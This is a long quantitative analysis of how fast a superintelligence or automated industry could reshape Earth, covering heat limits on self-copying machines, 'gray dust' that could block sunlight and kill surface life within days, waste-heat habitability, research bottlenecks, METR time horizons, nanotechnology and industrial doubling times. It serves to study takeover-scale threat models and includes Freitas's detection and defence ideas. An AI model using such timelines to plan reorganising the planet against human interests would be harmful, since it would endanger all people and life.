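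The figure of 20 months holds up for the whole heat-limited stage, partly because two errors happen to cancel. Freitas presents it as the length of the last doubling and says the stage lasts about twice as long as that, which would make the total 40 months. But he calculates the last doubling from the heat of converting all 5 trillion tonnes, when it converts only half of them. Correcting this reduces the last doubling to about 10 months and the whole stage to about 20.

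Freitas's inputs are less certain. Only 23 per cent of living matter is carbon, and if machines made mostly of carbon could use only that part, they would give off less than a quarter of the heat and could finish in under five months. Recent estimates of the carbon in living things are about half of his, which would halve the time again. But the Earth radiates heat less easily than a black ball, and he calculates that this would add about 40 per cent to the time. All these cases fall between two months and a little over two years.

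The energy supply gives a similar answer. If all 5 trillion tonnes burned like wood, they would release about 10^23 joules, a fifth of what Freitas's machines need to convert everything. The machines would have to get the rest from sunlight. Freitas estimates that collectors covering all the land could gather 6 × 10^15 watts. At that rate, collecting the rest would take about two years.

The time depends mostly on how much heat the machines give off and how hot the planet may become. The table gives Freitas's figures, recalculated for the full 5 trillion tonnes.

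| Average temperature of the Earth's surface | At 100 million joules per kilogram | At 10 million | At 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C, a rise of 4 degrees) | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 16 weeks | 11 days | 27 hours |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 7 weeks | 5 days | 12 hours |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 16 days | 38 hours | 4 hours |
| 500 K (227 °C) | 4 days | 9 hours | under an hour |

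Leitl's estimate of a few days for transforming the Earth's surface requires either great heat or very efficient machines. If the machines use 100 million joules per kilogram, finishing in four days means an average temperature of 500 K (about 227 °C). Wood and paper can catch fire at about that temperature, so much of the material the machines need would burn before they could use it. At 10 million joules per kilogram, finishing in five days means a worldwide average of 47 °C. Living things use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so machines that use only 10 million would have to be several times as efficient as life.

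Much better efficiency may be possible. Drexler calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might give off as little as 100,000 joules per kilogram, in which case a few hours would be enough even with a small rise in temperature. Freitas knew of no design that could be that efficient, and he expected machines that could digest thousands of different natural substances to be inefficient, at least at first.

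Another way around the limit would be to put the heat into the sea, which could absorb the heat from burning all living matter and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. But nearly all living matter by weight is on land, and air conducts heat badly, so something would have to pipe or blow the heat to the sea within days.

Leitl's claim fails if it also includes rebuilding the soil. The top 2 metres of land weigh about 450 trillion tonnes. Converting that mass at 100 million joules per kilogram would take hundreds of times the energy stored in all living things, and doing it in three days would heat the Earth's surface to about 1,600 K. Machines that used rock as raw material and ran on sunlight would be far slower. Freitas calculates that they would need 2.6 years to convert the top centimetre of the continents, which works out to about 260 years per metre.

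Self-copying machines could block sunlight much sooner than they could transform the ground. Freitas describes a "gray dust" of airborne machines, about half a micrometre across, that build themselves from carbon dioxide and other gases and run on sunlight. He estimates that they could copy themselves every 46 minutes and block out the Sun in two days. But his own formula for their energy supply gives copying times of one to four hours, which would extend the two days to between three and eleven, even if the dust starts out evenly spread.

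This cloud would weigh only about 370 million tonnes, as much as people add to their buildings and other objects in four or five days. Once it blocked the sunlight, plants would be in darkness and the cloud would stop growing exponentially, because new machines would be in the shade of old ones. Days is therefore a plausible timescale for killing most life on the surface, but not for turning its matter into something else.

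Freitas's main purpose was defence, and he argued that fast replicators would be detectable. Machines spreading over the sea floor would warm the water measurably once they weighed 20,000 tonnes in total, less than a billionth of the mass of carbon in the sea. To clear gray dust, he proposed a fleet of robots that do not copy themselves, weighing 88,000 tonnes and carrying a fine net that could sweep the whole atmosphere in a day. Bradbury's 2002 argument that somebody would notice a fast-growing AI relied on this paper. But with a doubling time of minutes, a warning would help only if people had already built the 88,000 tonnes of robots.

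### Industry that leaves the biosphere alone

An industry that wanted to spare the living surface would meet a heat limit too, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out the consequences with a simple energy balance. The Earth has to radiate the sunlight it absorbs plus the heat from industry. If the industrial heat is a fraction q of the absorbed sunlight, the surface temperature rises from T₀ to

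T = T₀(1 + q)^(1/4)

The Earth's average temperature is 288 K, so extra heat equal to 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.7 K before feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and the eventual warming would probably be nearer 2 K.

The Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight. People now use about 19 terawatts, based on the Energy Institute's figures. Their use would have to grow 64-fold, or double six times, to reach 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight, which is about 1,200 terawatts.

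So far, the direct heat from industry is unimportant. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. But while ending fossil fuel use would stop greenhouse warming from increasing, direct heating would continue with any power source that adds heat to the planet, including clean ones such as fusion.

Balbi and Lingam use two danger levels for warming. Ecological models suggest that a quick rise of about 6 K could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. With a rise of about 42 K, large amounts of water vapour reach the upper atmosphere, and the planet begins to lose its water to space. The table shows how far away each level is.

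| Industrial heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings from today | Doubling every 29 years, as in recent decades | Doubling every year | Doubling every fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 K | 6 | 175 years | 6 years | 12 weeks |
| 9% | 6 K | 9 | 265 years | 9 years | 18 weeks |
| 72% | 42 K | 12 | 355 years | 12 years | 24 weeks |

They conclude that energy use growing by about 1 per cent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. Starting from today's energy use, their formula gives about 630 years to the first danger level and 850 to the second. The sea would take much longer to escape into space, but an average temperature of 57 °C would kill people and most other animals well before then.

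The bottom row is probably too generous. A planet with oceans can't keep radiating more heat by warming slightly, because the warming adds water vapour, which blocks the heat. Climate physicists put the limit at around 300 watts per square metre, about 60 more than the Earth radiates now. Heat from industry would push the Earth past that limit after about 11 doublings, and the surface would then keep heating until the sea boiled.

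Engineers could postpone these limits with solar panels on the ground, which mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway and add heat only by being darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives perfectly black panels about 30 per cent of the heating of a fusion plant with the same output, which would allow a little under two more doublings of energy use. Power beamed down from orbiting collectors doesn't have this advantage, because all of it is energy the Earth would not otherwise have received.

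A sunshade in space could let industry release more heat without warming the Earth. If it blocked all sunlight, plants would have to grow under lamps, and industry could release at most 121,000 terawatts, the amount of sunlight the Earth absorbs now. That limit is between 12 and 13 doublings above present energy use. If energy use doubled every fortnight, it would reach the limit in about six months.

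Growth past this point has to move into space or slow down. In space, each new collector adds its own surface for radiating heat. A thin black plate facing the Sun at the Earth's distance settles at about 331 K, or 58 °C, without a cooling system, because it radiates from both sides. A million plates would be no hotter than one if they were spaced far enough apart not to heat one another.

Such plates would need little material. Leitl remarked that people have poor intuitions about what a cubic kilometre of rock in space could become if machines spread it out in sunlight. Cut into sheets a millimetre thick, that much rock would cover a million square kilometres and catch about 1,360 terawatts, more than the 1 per cent allowance for industrial heat on Earth.

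An industry could send its first factories into space long before it overheated the Earth's surface. Large rockets burn roughly 500 million joules of fuel for each kilogram they put into orbit. Within the 1 per cent allowance, they could lift 77 billion tonnes a year, more than twice the mass people now add each year to their buildings, roads and other objects.

A superintelligence that didn't care about life could accept a hotter Earth. It would have some reason to limit the temperature, because electronics and chemistry work better when cool, but it could use the sea as a coolant for a while. Warming the sea by 80 degrees takes nearly 5 × 10^26 joules. If building each kilogram releases 100 million joules of heat, the sea could absorb the heat from building about 4,000 times the mass of everything humans have made, or 12 more doublings. If human industry grew from its present mass, doubling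 every fortnight, the sea could delay the move into space by about 24 weeks.

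## How quickly the necessary machines could be invented

Nobody has built a machine that can digest a forest or lift a planet into space, so a superintelligence would have to invent such machines before heat could slow them down. In Leitl's timetable, a superintelligence needed almost no time for research that he thought would take people a decade. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, is more cautious. Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to invent things radically faster than people could. A year or two into that process, Cotra thinks, they would probably have molecular nanotechnology, which builds objects by placing molecules exactly, or spacecraft that fly at nearly the speed of light.

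The best criticism of this forecast is *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It separates two claims in the argument. The first is that AIs would soon far surpass human experts if they did all AI research themselves, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could build almost any technology within a couple of years. But the time must depend on the technology, since a nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, whoever makes it. Almost nobody has estimated how hard particular machines would be to develop, though many people have estimated how capable AI will become.

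Epoch AI proposes a three-step remedy. Someone first picks a technology and defines it precisely, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. They then state how many AIs they assume there are, how fast the AIs run and what equipment they can move. Finally, they estimate how long those AIs would need. They can repeat the estimate with AIs that work a hundred times faster and see how much the answer changes.

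Epoch AI argues that most existing forecasts are about economic output, which is a poor guide to when a particular machine will exist. Some writers point out that fruit-fly populations can double in days, but that only shows that physical things can multiply quickly. Exploratory engineering, or working out from known physics what future machines could do, is a better guide. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's study of self-copying probes is an example, but it doesn't specify what AI could contribute. Epoch AI could find only one public example that does, Damon Binder's design for solar power in an economy with plenty of robots.

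Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for this kind of engineering. Epoch AI replies with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation gives a rocket's final speed as

v = u ln(M/m)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, M is the rocket's mass at launch and m is its mass when the fuel is gone. Escaping from the Earth takes 11.2 kilometres a second, ignoring air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh 12 times as much at launch as it does at the end. Gunpowder gives about 1 kilometre a second, and the ratio becomes 73,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that gunpowder was hopeless and liquid fuel was promising, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke was similarly about 19 years early with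 his plan for relaying radio and telephone signals around the world from three satellites.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples. In both, the calculation showed that a machine was possible but not when anyone would build it, which took another 41 and 19 years. Still, such calculations can rule out some machines, however clever the inventor. For a chemical rocket to reach even a tenth of the speed of light, the ratio of its mass with fuel to its mass without fuel would have to be a number with about 2,900 digits, so Cotra's AIs would need a completely different engine.

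It is also hard to predict what a superintelligence could do, so Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that are only as good as the top human experts. If they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Their failure wouldn't rule out success by a superintelligence, which might find a route they would miss, but examining why their plan failed would at least identify the extra ability that the fast forecast depends on.

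### Copies, speed and better models

The world has about 10 million scientists, and training another takes decades, whereas an AI company can add a researcher by starting another copy of a program. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an example that starts with 10 million digital workers. Each year, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AIs that a given set of chips can run. If AI research made three years of that progress in one, the same chips could run about 270 million workers a year later. The workers could share whatever one of them learned, and they might also think faster. At 60 times human speed, each would do an hour's thinking in a minute.

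The models would improve too. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and eventually use robots to build more chip factories. Training a leading new model takes about three months. Introducing a new chip technology in factories and producing a large stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect these delays to shrink as AI improves, but they still think it very unlikely that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days.

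Whether the software loop speeds up depends on how many times the software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. Call that number r. In the simplest model, the size of the AI workforce rises in step with the quality of the software, and r applies to all the effort spent so far. Each doubling of quality then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last. At 0.4, it takes nearly three times as long, and the explosion fizzles out. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone and about 90 per cent for all three loops together, before allowing for obstacles such as regulation or war.

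These loops produce better AI, but that alone doesn't show that other kinds of machines would improve too. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. That is a tenfold increase in pace, smaller than the roughly hundredfold increase in the number of researchers in 80,000 Hours' example.

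Cotra's timetable could require research to speed up more than tenfold. If humans alone would take 50 years to develop molecular nanotechnology, a tenfold speedup would shorten that to five years, and finishing in a year or two would require a speedup of 25 to 50 times. The forecast depends on how long humans alone would take, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### The slowest step

Faster thinking speeds up only the part of a project that consists of thinking. The same problem arises when programmers divide a calculation among many processors, and the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described it in 1967. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let thinking become s times faster while everything else stays the same. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

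1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time needed to invent a machine and experiments take up the rest, making thinking 1,000 times faster would make invention about 9.9 times faster, since 1/(0.1 + 0.0009) ≈ 9.9. Even infinitely fast thinking would make invention only 10 times faster, because the experiments would still take as long as before.

The table applies the formula to a project that now takes ten years. Thinking is 1,000 times faster in every case.

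| Share of the time spent thinking | Experiments at today's speed | Experiments 10 times faster | Experiments 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 6 months | 20 days |
| 90% | 1 year | 40 days | 7 days |
| 99% | 40 days | 7 days | 4 days |

Leitl's figure of a few days for transforming the Earth's surface fits only the most favourable cases in the table. A superintelligence would have to keep the project's total waiting time under four days to shorten his decade of research a thousandfold.

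In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses the same problem in terms of the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a project achieves when only the intelligence applied to it increases. He lists several things that hold back even a very intelligent researcher. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, the data may not exist yet, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People and their laws restrict what anyone may do, and physical laws cannot be broken. He expects these factors to slow AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later. In biology, he suggests AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

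Amodei also expects using AI to improve AI to matter less than people imagine, because a smarter researcher still has to wait for the same experiments. Readers of the essay on the web forum LessWrong objected strongly to this. One complained that he seemed to assume a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest humans, when AIs could become far smarter and far more numerous. This reader expected that if AIs surpassed the best human experts in 2027 and whoever was in control went as fast as possible, energy production would grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. Energy production would have to double 33 times in eight years, or about once every three months, and would reach about a two-thousandth of the Sun's output.

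### Fewer and faster experiments

Another reader replied that nobody can be confident a bottleneck is unavoidable, because AI may put more thought into a subject than all of civilisation has so far. The formula does treat the share of time spent on experiments as fixed, but a good researcher can reduce it.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Engineers can test a wing on a computer because they know the equations for moving air and can solve them well enough. Chemistry is harder to simulate, because the computation needed for an exact quantum calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations. One popular method needs computation roughly proportional to the cube of the number of atoms, so a million times more computing power allows only about 100 times as many atoms. Its common versions also describe the weak attraction between neighbouring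 molecules badly, which is a serious flaw when designing tiny parts that slide past one another. AI may well find better methods, but somebody would have to check them against experiments on real molecules.

Running experiments in parallel saves time when they are independent. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand materials in the time one laboratory needs to test one. But they can't complete a year-long test in a week, and they don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

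Choosing experiments better can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose one part out of 1,000 is faulty. Testing the parts one at a time may take 999 tests, but if whole groups can be tested together, halving the group each time finds the fault in ten. The search is then about a hundred times shorter, even though each test takes just as long. A superintelligence might find many savings of this kind, but a new technology must still require some minimum number of tests, and nobody knows what that number is.

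Better equipment speeds up the experiments themselves. A reader of Amodei's essay thought that robots about as capable as people would make experiments at least ten times faster than those done by human hands, and that nanotechnology would then speed them up again. In the table, a tenfold improvement in experiments turns a year into 40 days. This is a good argument about the later stages of a technological explosion, but the robots can't speed up the experiments needed to invent the first of them.

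### A theorem and a drug

Mathematics shows how fast AI can work when a problem needs no experiments. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Existing data centres were enough to prove the theorem, whereas Minsky's imaginary machine turned the Earth into computers to do so. More proofs quickly followed, and thezvi notes that Google has begun to contribute too.

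A drug designed by AI can still take years to test and approve. Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), AI identified the protein the drug acts on and designed the molecule. In an earlier trial, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks. Phase 3, the final stage of testing, should include 320 patients and follow each through 52 weeks of treatment. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of this stage, under favourable conditions.

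A smarter AI could not fit 52 weeks of treatment into a month. It might shorten the other two or three years, when doctors find patients, analysts study the results and regulators decide. It might also find an early sign in the blood that predicts the condition of a patient's lungs a year later, but researchers would need to follow patients for a year to confirm this.

Neither case is typical of the machines that a planet-sized industry would need. A proof requires almost no contact with the physical world, while a drug has to work safely in people and meet rules that protect them. A factory on Mercury could fail many times without hurting anyone, but it would have to run for months in heat and vacuum before its designers knew which parts wore out first.

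### What task length measures

METR's main yardstick is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR updated its figures in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, the best models could finish tasks with checkable answers that take a human expert about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

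At that rate, the time horizon would reach 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's full-time work, before the end of 2029. This trend is a reason to take the first half of Cotra's forecast seriously, but a time horizon doesn't include time spent waiting. An AI that could do all the paperwork, planning and analysis for a drug trial would have an enormous time horizon, but the patients would still have to take the drug for a year.

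The tasks are also tidier than most research. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, and few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource or penalise mistakes. Building rockets differs from these tasks in all four respects.

Some of the new tests require judgement. METR asked models to design tests that its own researchers could use, and its staff found none of the designs good enough, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at work that needs judgement too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar at designing tests, whereas every model had been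 clearly below it a year earlier. Faisal adds that the figures for how long the new tasks take people are mostly estimates and that there are few judgement tasks, so the rate of improvement on judgement tasks is hard to predict.

AI was much further behind at physical work in January, when METR (2026) reported that time horizons vary enormously between fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a reported horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

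Companies' own records give shorter horizons than the benchmark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. The absolute numbers depend heavily on the 80 per cent threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79 per cent of the time, while their success rate was 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

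Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, calling it proprietary. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the change. Cotra wrote that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but asked for much more and better evidence.

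A doubling in the pace of AI research is a real start to the feedback loop, but this is the field that suits AI best, because the work takes place almost entirely inside computers and produces results within hours or weeks. Research on new materials and machines will probably speed up later and by less, at least until robots can run the laboratories.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a good test of the fast forecast because it would make so much else easier. In 1981, Drexler proposed designing proteins as the first tools for building with molecules. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* described a more ambitious goal of tiny arms, gears and conveyor belts made of diamond-like material and working in a vacuum. The arms would press reactive molecules together so that they bonded only at a chosen spot. Drexler calculated that a one-kilogram factory of this kind could make about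 a kilogram of products in an hour. If those products were more factories, the number of factories would double about every hour.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in 2001 that such a machine could not work. An arm that moved one atom would also have to control the atoms around it, and the "fingers" needed to do this would not fit in so small a space. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

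Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins in a programmed order by holding reactive molecules in the right position. In a published exchange of letters in 2003, Smalley wrote that ribosomes and enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would use a different chemistry, with mechanical arms in place of water and drifting molecules.

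The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow a program to build things, but not that one can build diamond. Experiments have since weakened Smalley's argument about sticky fingers. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. Smalley had better grounds for doubting that anyone knew the chemistry for a general-purpose builder.

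The US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006, at the request of Congress. Its committee accepted that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict their speed, error rate or energy efficiency, or which research would lead to them. It recommended funding experiments to connect the theory to working devices.

Two decades later, researchers have many of the techniques that Drexler's first route required. They can fold DNA into almost any small shape, and they can use AI to predict how proteins fold and to design new ones. In 2013, chemists led by David Leigh in Manchester made an artificial molecule that moves along a track and joins three amino acids in order. Each link took about half a day, while a bacterial ribosome makes around 20 links a second. No laboratory has publicly shown a machine that can build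 a wide range of hard materials atom by atom, or one that can build a copy of itself.

Current technology is still far from producing the necessary machines. In 1989, IBM researchers spent 22 hours arranging 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name. At that pace, Freitas's smallest replicator, which has 70 million atoms, would take 5,000 years to assemble, even if every atom stayed where they put it. His design is meant to copy itself in about 100 seconds, about 1.6 billion times faster. Today's instruments are much faster than those of 1989, but not by anything close to that factor.

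Building the factory would take many steps. Crude tools would make slightly better ones, which would make better ones still, and each generation would need testing before the next could begin. If the route takes 50 generations of three months each, the project lasts more than 12 years, no matter how fast the designers think. If each generation takes a week, it lasts about a year. If the first generation takes three months, but better tools let each later one take 10 per cent less time than the one before, all 50 take about two and a half years.

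Cotra's timeline of a year or two is therefore possible for molecular nanotechnology if the chain of experiments is short or speeds up quickly, but far too optimistic otherwise. The figures of 50 generations and three months are only illustrations. Chemists could begin replacing them with defensible estimates now, which is the sort of work Epoch AI is asking for.

A superintelligence wouldn't have to wait for nanotechnology before it started reorganising the planets, though. Solar panels, rockets, furnaces and industrial robots already exist, and a set of factories can copy itself without building anything atom by atom. The long and uncertain wait is for machines that can copy themselves in hours. For an industry made of steel and silicon, most of what remains to be invented is robots that can do the jobs people still do by hand.

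## How fast automated industry could multiply

A company that builds a second factory today needs more workers, and a person takes about two decades to reach working age. Robots able to do every factory job would remove that limit, because factories could make more of them. This would lead to an industrial explosion, a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. The doubling time of this automated industry depends mainly on how quickly machinery can produce more machinery. National statistics already contain most of the numbers needed to estimate that rate for present-day machines.

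### Two rough estimates

In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average, and the best firms about three times as much. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these factors gives a one-off gain of roughly tenfold. Robots replace the workers in the second stage, and nanotechnology replaces the robots in the third.

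The tenfold figure is probably too high, since better workers can't get ten times as much steel out of the same furnaces. The robot stage matters more, because growth can compound only once machines replace the workers too. Forethought estimates in two ways how long the first doubling in that stage would take.

One way to estimate how fast automated industry could double is to compare the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturers used 5.4 trillion dollars' worth of buildings and equipment to add 2.6 trillion dollars of value (Davidson and Hadshar mistakenly wrote billions). If all of that added value had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Accounting for labour costs lengthens this estimate, but running factories round the clock shortens it. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management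 could cut the time by a further factor of two to four, and they estimate that industry could double in a year or less.

The other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and twice as productively, does 240,000 dollars' worth of work a year. If it costs 100,000 dollars to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price is based on a factory that recovers its building costs over many years. If the usual period is ten years and robots double every year, the factory has to recover those costs ten times faster. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years, and removing the wages of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

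The note's headline estimate is about a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", so the headline figure is less certain than it appears. Both methods also treat a dollar of output as if it could become any machine, but US manufacturing includes bakeries, whose output can't be used to build machines.

### Following the whole supply chain

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, deals with that problem in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses input-output tables, in which a government records what every industry buys from every other. The tables show how much electricity, ore and machining goes into each dollar's worth of aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables show what buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

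The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is accurate for a five-year forecast, but the American economy changed far less between 1945 and 1950 than today's economy would in becoming a robot economy.

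From the tables Binder calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. It takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann. Let x be a list of what each industry produces in a year. A is the table of materials and services that industries use up, D is the table of replacements for worn-out equipment, and K is the table of equipment they need for each dollar of yearly output. An economy growing at a rate λ must also add new equipment worth λKx every year, so

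x = Ax + Dx + λKx

In a hypothetical economy with a single industry, each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, leaving 50 cents for expansion. If it takes 80 cents of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the growth rate λ is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.1 years.

An economy with hundreds of industries grows fastest with the one mix of outputs that lets every industry expand at the same rate, with no output left over. To match that mix, the American economy would have to raise machinery from 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to nearly 20.

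Binder's main calculation covers 398 industries as they worked in 2017. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times and adds one cost at a time. The columns differ in how heavily factories use their equipment.

| Costs included | As in 2017 | Full capacity in existing shifts | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and AI | 14 months | 11 months | 10 months | 6 months |
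| Also the cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 12 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Also poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 16 months | 13 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 18 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Also spending on people's needs and wants | 36 months | 28 months | 26 months | 15 months |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* places a robot economy between the last two columns, so it would double in 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything. The cost of the robots has little effect on the doubling time because it is small compared with the value of their work. A 30,000-dollar robot that works day and night, replacing labour that costs 30 dollars an hour, pays for itself in six weeks.

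The doubling time is more sensitive to those costs than Binder's summary suggests. Binder writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would have no significant effect. But in his tables, with factories running round the clock, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18 if robot bodies are ten times as expensive and AI workers need ten times as much computing. The computing estimate could easily be off by that much, since the amount needed to match a human brain is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

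Most metals are plentiful enough for the economy to double several times, but oil is not. Building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. If the power came from a grid of solar panels and batteries at the prices expected for 2030, the economy would double in about 18 months, not counting construction delays.

All these figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has plenty of shops and offices but few factories that make machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation, which is slow to expand, would take about four years to double the first time and about two years the second. During those first few years, the number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions.

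Growth this fast also depends on continued reinvestment. An economy that spent half its output on its people would double every 20 months instead of every 10. But rivalry would push owners to reinvest at these growth rates. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

### Old methods and short delays

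American factories in 2017 were poorly suited to rapid growth with robot labour, because their owners had spent decades buying machinery to employ fewer people. This makes sense when workers are expensive, but it means there is more equipment to copy. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can reproduce itself sooner than a modern mill with five workers and much more machinery. Binder finds that the growth rate possible with free labour has more than halved since 1947, but a robot economy could return to the older methods.

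Automated industry could also do without offices and drivers' cabs, and build machines that wear out quickly. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine designed to last 30 years would wear out in an economy a billion times larger, so nearly all of its durability would be wasted. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This growth would require no new technology apart from the robots and their AI, although the savings from flimsier machines are partly guesswork.

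Better machines eventually stop helping much, because new equipment takes time to arrive and start work. Suppose machines make r times their own value in new machines every year, and each new machine starts work after a delay τ. The machines that start work today came from an industry that was smaller by a factor of e^(−λτ), so the growth rate satisfies

λ = r × e^(−λτ)

| Time for machines to make their own value | Doubling time with no delay | With a one-week delay | With a six-month delay |
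|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 months | 8½ months | 12 months |
| 5 weeks | 24 days | 29 days | 3 months |
| 4 days | 2.8 days | 6 days | 6 weeks |

If factories take six months to build, making machines about 90 times more productive makes industry double only about eight times as fast. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, close to the record for a large plant, and most factories take one to two years. To double its industry every fortnight, a superintelligence would therefore have to shorten building times drastically as well as improve the machines.

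### A power grid that copies itself

Energy is the slowest part of present-day industry to reproduce. Binder calculates that if factories ran round the clock and equipment for human workers were removed, industry would grow at a rate of about 1.15 a year before delays, doubling every seven months. If the same economy got all its power from today's solar panels, the rate would fall to 0.48, a doubling every 17 months. It would fall because industry can't keep growing faster than the grid that powers it, and the solar-powered grid must run for about 1.6 years to produce the energy that went into building it, a period called the energy payback time.

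Binder therefore designed the lightest solar grid he thought could work. Most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. His would last one year and look like the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over fields. Each square metre would weigh about 100 grams, including the steel staples that hold it down, and would take 4.1 million joules to make. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, a family of crystals that work in films half a micrometre thick.

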